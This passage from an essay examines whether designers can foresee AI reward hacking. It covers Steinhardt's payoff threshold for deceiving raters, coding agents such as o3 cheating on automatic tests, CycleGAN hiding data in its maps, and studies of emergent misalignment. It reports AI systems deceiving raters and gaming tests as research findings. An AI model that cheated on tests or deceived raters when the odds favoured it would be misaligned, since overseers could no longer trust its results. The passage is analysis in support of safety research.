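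A more precise prediction did less well. Steinhardt expected blatant deception to appear suddenly, because it pays only when it almost always works. Let h be the reward for honest work, u the reward for undetected deception and c the reward when the rater catches it. Deception with a success rate p pays if

p × u + (1 − p) × c > h, which means p > (h − c) / (u − c)

Steinhardt's illustrative ratings of h = 6, u = 6.5 and c = 1 give a threshold of 5 / 5.5, or about 91%. A model would therefore not try to fool raters if it could succeed 90% of the time, but would always try if it could succeed 92% of the time.

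Coding agents started cheating long before they could hide it reliably. Monitors caught most of the cheating on Zhong and colleagues' simpler tasks, and METR's researchers could see o3 replacing the timer. The formula predicts this when the rewards come from automatic tests. A successful cheat gets a reward of 1, and a failed one gets 0, the same as any other failure. If honest attempts at a task pass 10% of the time, their expected reward is h = 0.1, and cheating has a higher expected reward once it works more than one time in ten. Steinhardt's reasoning was sound, but the example assumed a human rater who punishes deception, and much of the later training used automatic tests that gave no extra penalty for it.

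It is especially hard to predict when training will produce an ability. In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI progress, and the forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by the middle of 2022. The actual best score was about 50%.

Steinhardt's principles also explain several abilities that had already appeared, but this is weak support because nobody has counted the abilities that would have lowered the loss and never emerged. As Steinhardt acknowledges, the loss may stop falling, or a model may lower it in some other way. The method gives designers a list of abilities to test for, some of which won't emerge.

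### Blaming the specification

Another view is that designers have nothing mysterious to foresee, because every exploit satisfied instructions that somebody wrote, and changing those instructions usually stopped it. UnHerd took this position on CycleGAN, blaming the people who set the task.

Designers could have predicted some of the cases in Dharna and colleagues' collection from published precedents. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had stored. The agent left the first building, then stopped in a part of town with animated water and flowers, where the picture kept changing. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem. Researchers had already named this trap the "noisy TV" problem, because an agent that seeks novelty can get stuck in front of a flickering screen.

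Another case is harder to blame on carelessness. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a network to control the magnets of a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable using coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists already knew that nobody should use the coils this way, but this was so obvious to them that nobody had written it down. They asked the team not to do it again, and the team removed the coils from the network's control.

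Dharna and colleagues observe that experienced developers expect loopholes in most reward functions, and they also use this observation to answer the charge of carelessness. If careful specialists still produce loopholes, carelessness can't be the general explanation. The theorem about hackable rewards supports this, since it implies that almost no proxy is entirely safe, however carefully someone writes it.

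This reply excuses a designer for writing a flawed objective, but it makes trusting that objective harder to excuse, because a designer who expects loopholes has every reason to watch what the system does. The strongest version of the complaint is therefore that designers failed to check the system's behaviour. It has some force against anyone who reports a score without looking at how the system achieved it, and much less against a team that finds an exploit during testing and fixes it.

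### Cases chosen for surprise

All these positions draw on the same stories, and how those stories came to light limits what they can prove. The 26 accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected represent the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources. The collection consists mostly of surprises that arose during other research, with few staged tests of misbehaviour.

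The collection thus included only cases that were surprising. Suppose 1,000 projects have an exploitable objective and the designers foresee the exploit in 900 of them. The other 100 projects produce surprises, and a collector publishes 26. If the designers had foreseen only 100 of the exploits, the collector could still publish 26 stories that read exactly the same. Because the collection doesn't count the exploits that designers foresaw, it is compatible with designers being nearly always right or nearly always wrong. It also omits exploits that nobody has noticed, which would make the designers' true record worse.

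Victoria Krakovna's public list of specification gaming, which began with 30 examples in April 2018, instead includes clear cases of gaming, whether or not they surprised anyone, and leaves out solutions that are merely unexpected. The list is better evidence of how systems game objectives, but it can't show how often they do so either, because it draws on earlier lists and examples sent in by volunteers.

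The collections are not independent. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both the 2018 anthology on digital evolution and its 2026 sequel, and Krakovna co-wrote the sequel. Famous cases such as the circling boat appear repeatedly, which can make such cases seem more common than they are.

Stories of past surprises are most useful as precedents. Sumeet Batra and colleagues, for instance, wanted a simulated humanoid to find as many ways of walking as possible, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed that a value of zero was unreachable. When they removed the rule that ended a trial after a fall, the robot dropped to the floor and moved along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. An earlier algorithm had found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which flipped over and walked upside down. Lehman and colleagues' anthology includes that story, and someone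 who had read it would have had good reason to doubt that zero was unreachable.

Another problem is that readers of these stories know the ending. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked participants to read about little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. Participants who had first read that a particular outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability, even when the report was false, and were largely unaware of the report's influence. They also overestimated how much other people had known without being told.

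Readers make that last mistake when they decide that CycleGAN's designers should have known. Selection and hindsight reinforce each other, because a collection contains only the exploits that designers missed, and hindsight makes each one look obvious. The reader then concludes that designers constantly miss obvious things. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that hindsight bias shrank, but did not disappear, when people had to explain how a study could have come out differently. For CycleGAN, that means remembering that training could also have ended in blurred reconstructions.

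### Asking researchers beforehand

Recording predictions before people know the result avoids both problems. Researchers have seldom done this for unexpected behaviour, but one partial example concerns a finding in *Emergent Misalignment*. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported there that models trained to write insecure code gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented insecure code as educational.

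Betley and colleagues were studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When they asked a model trained on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no. Their conference slides call the finding "a coincidental discovery".

Before publishing, the team led by Owain Evans ran what he called a "little survey". They showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising. Evans described the survey in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, and said he was not aware of any theory that had predicted the effect.

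This is better evidence than an anecdote because the respondents did not know the answer, but it is still weak evidence about foresight in general. The team ran the survey because the result had already surprised them, so the case was again selected for being surprising. One unexpected result is also little evidence of how well people predict. A researcher who gives each of 20 unlikely results a 5% chance should expect one of them to happen.

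The case shows a limit to working back from the loss. A model can lower its loss on insecure code by learning a narrow coding habit or by becoming more harmful in general, so someone who asks only what would lower the loss can't tell which will result. The harmful answers did nothing to lower the loss, unlike the code CycleGAN hid in its images. To predict those answers, a researcher would have needed to know how models generalise from their training to other subjects.

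Knowing about the effect has not made it easy to predict in a new model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points. But when the researchers trained open models of 4 billion to 671 billion weights twice each, some showed a significant effect both times and others only once. They also cite a study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. Models that were better aligned to begin with tended to get worse by more, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for about 36% of the variation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the reported rate depends on the training data and set-up as well as the model.

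*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested researchers' foresight about ordinary experiments on a larger scale. It gave 25 experts pairs of research ideas and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On language-processing research, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A language model trained on past results and able to search the literature was right 64.4% of the time. These rates cover all the pairs tested, including those whose results surprised nobody. However, choosing between two plausible methods may be harder than noticing an exploitable flaw in a reward, so the experts' score can't be applied directly to cheating.

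Even a large survey of this kind would not test whether researchers could think of the cheat themselves. Someone would have had to think of it before asking researchers in March 2017 how likely CycleGAN was to hide photographs in its maps, and the question would have given away most of the answer. Respondents might well have called it plausible. A harder test would be to describe a system's objective and training, ask people to list the ways it might cheat, and compare their lists with what it did.
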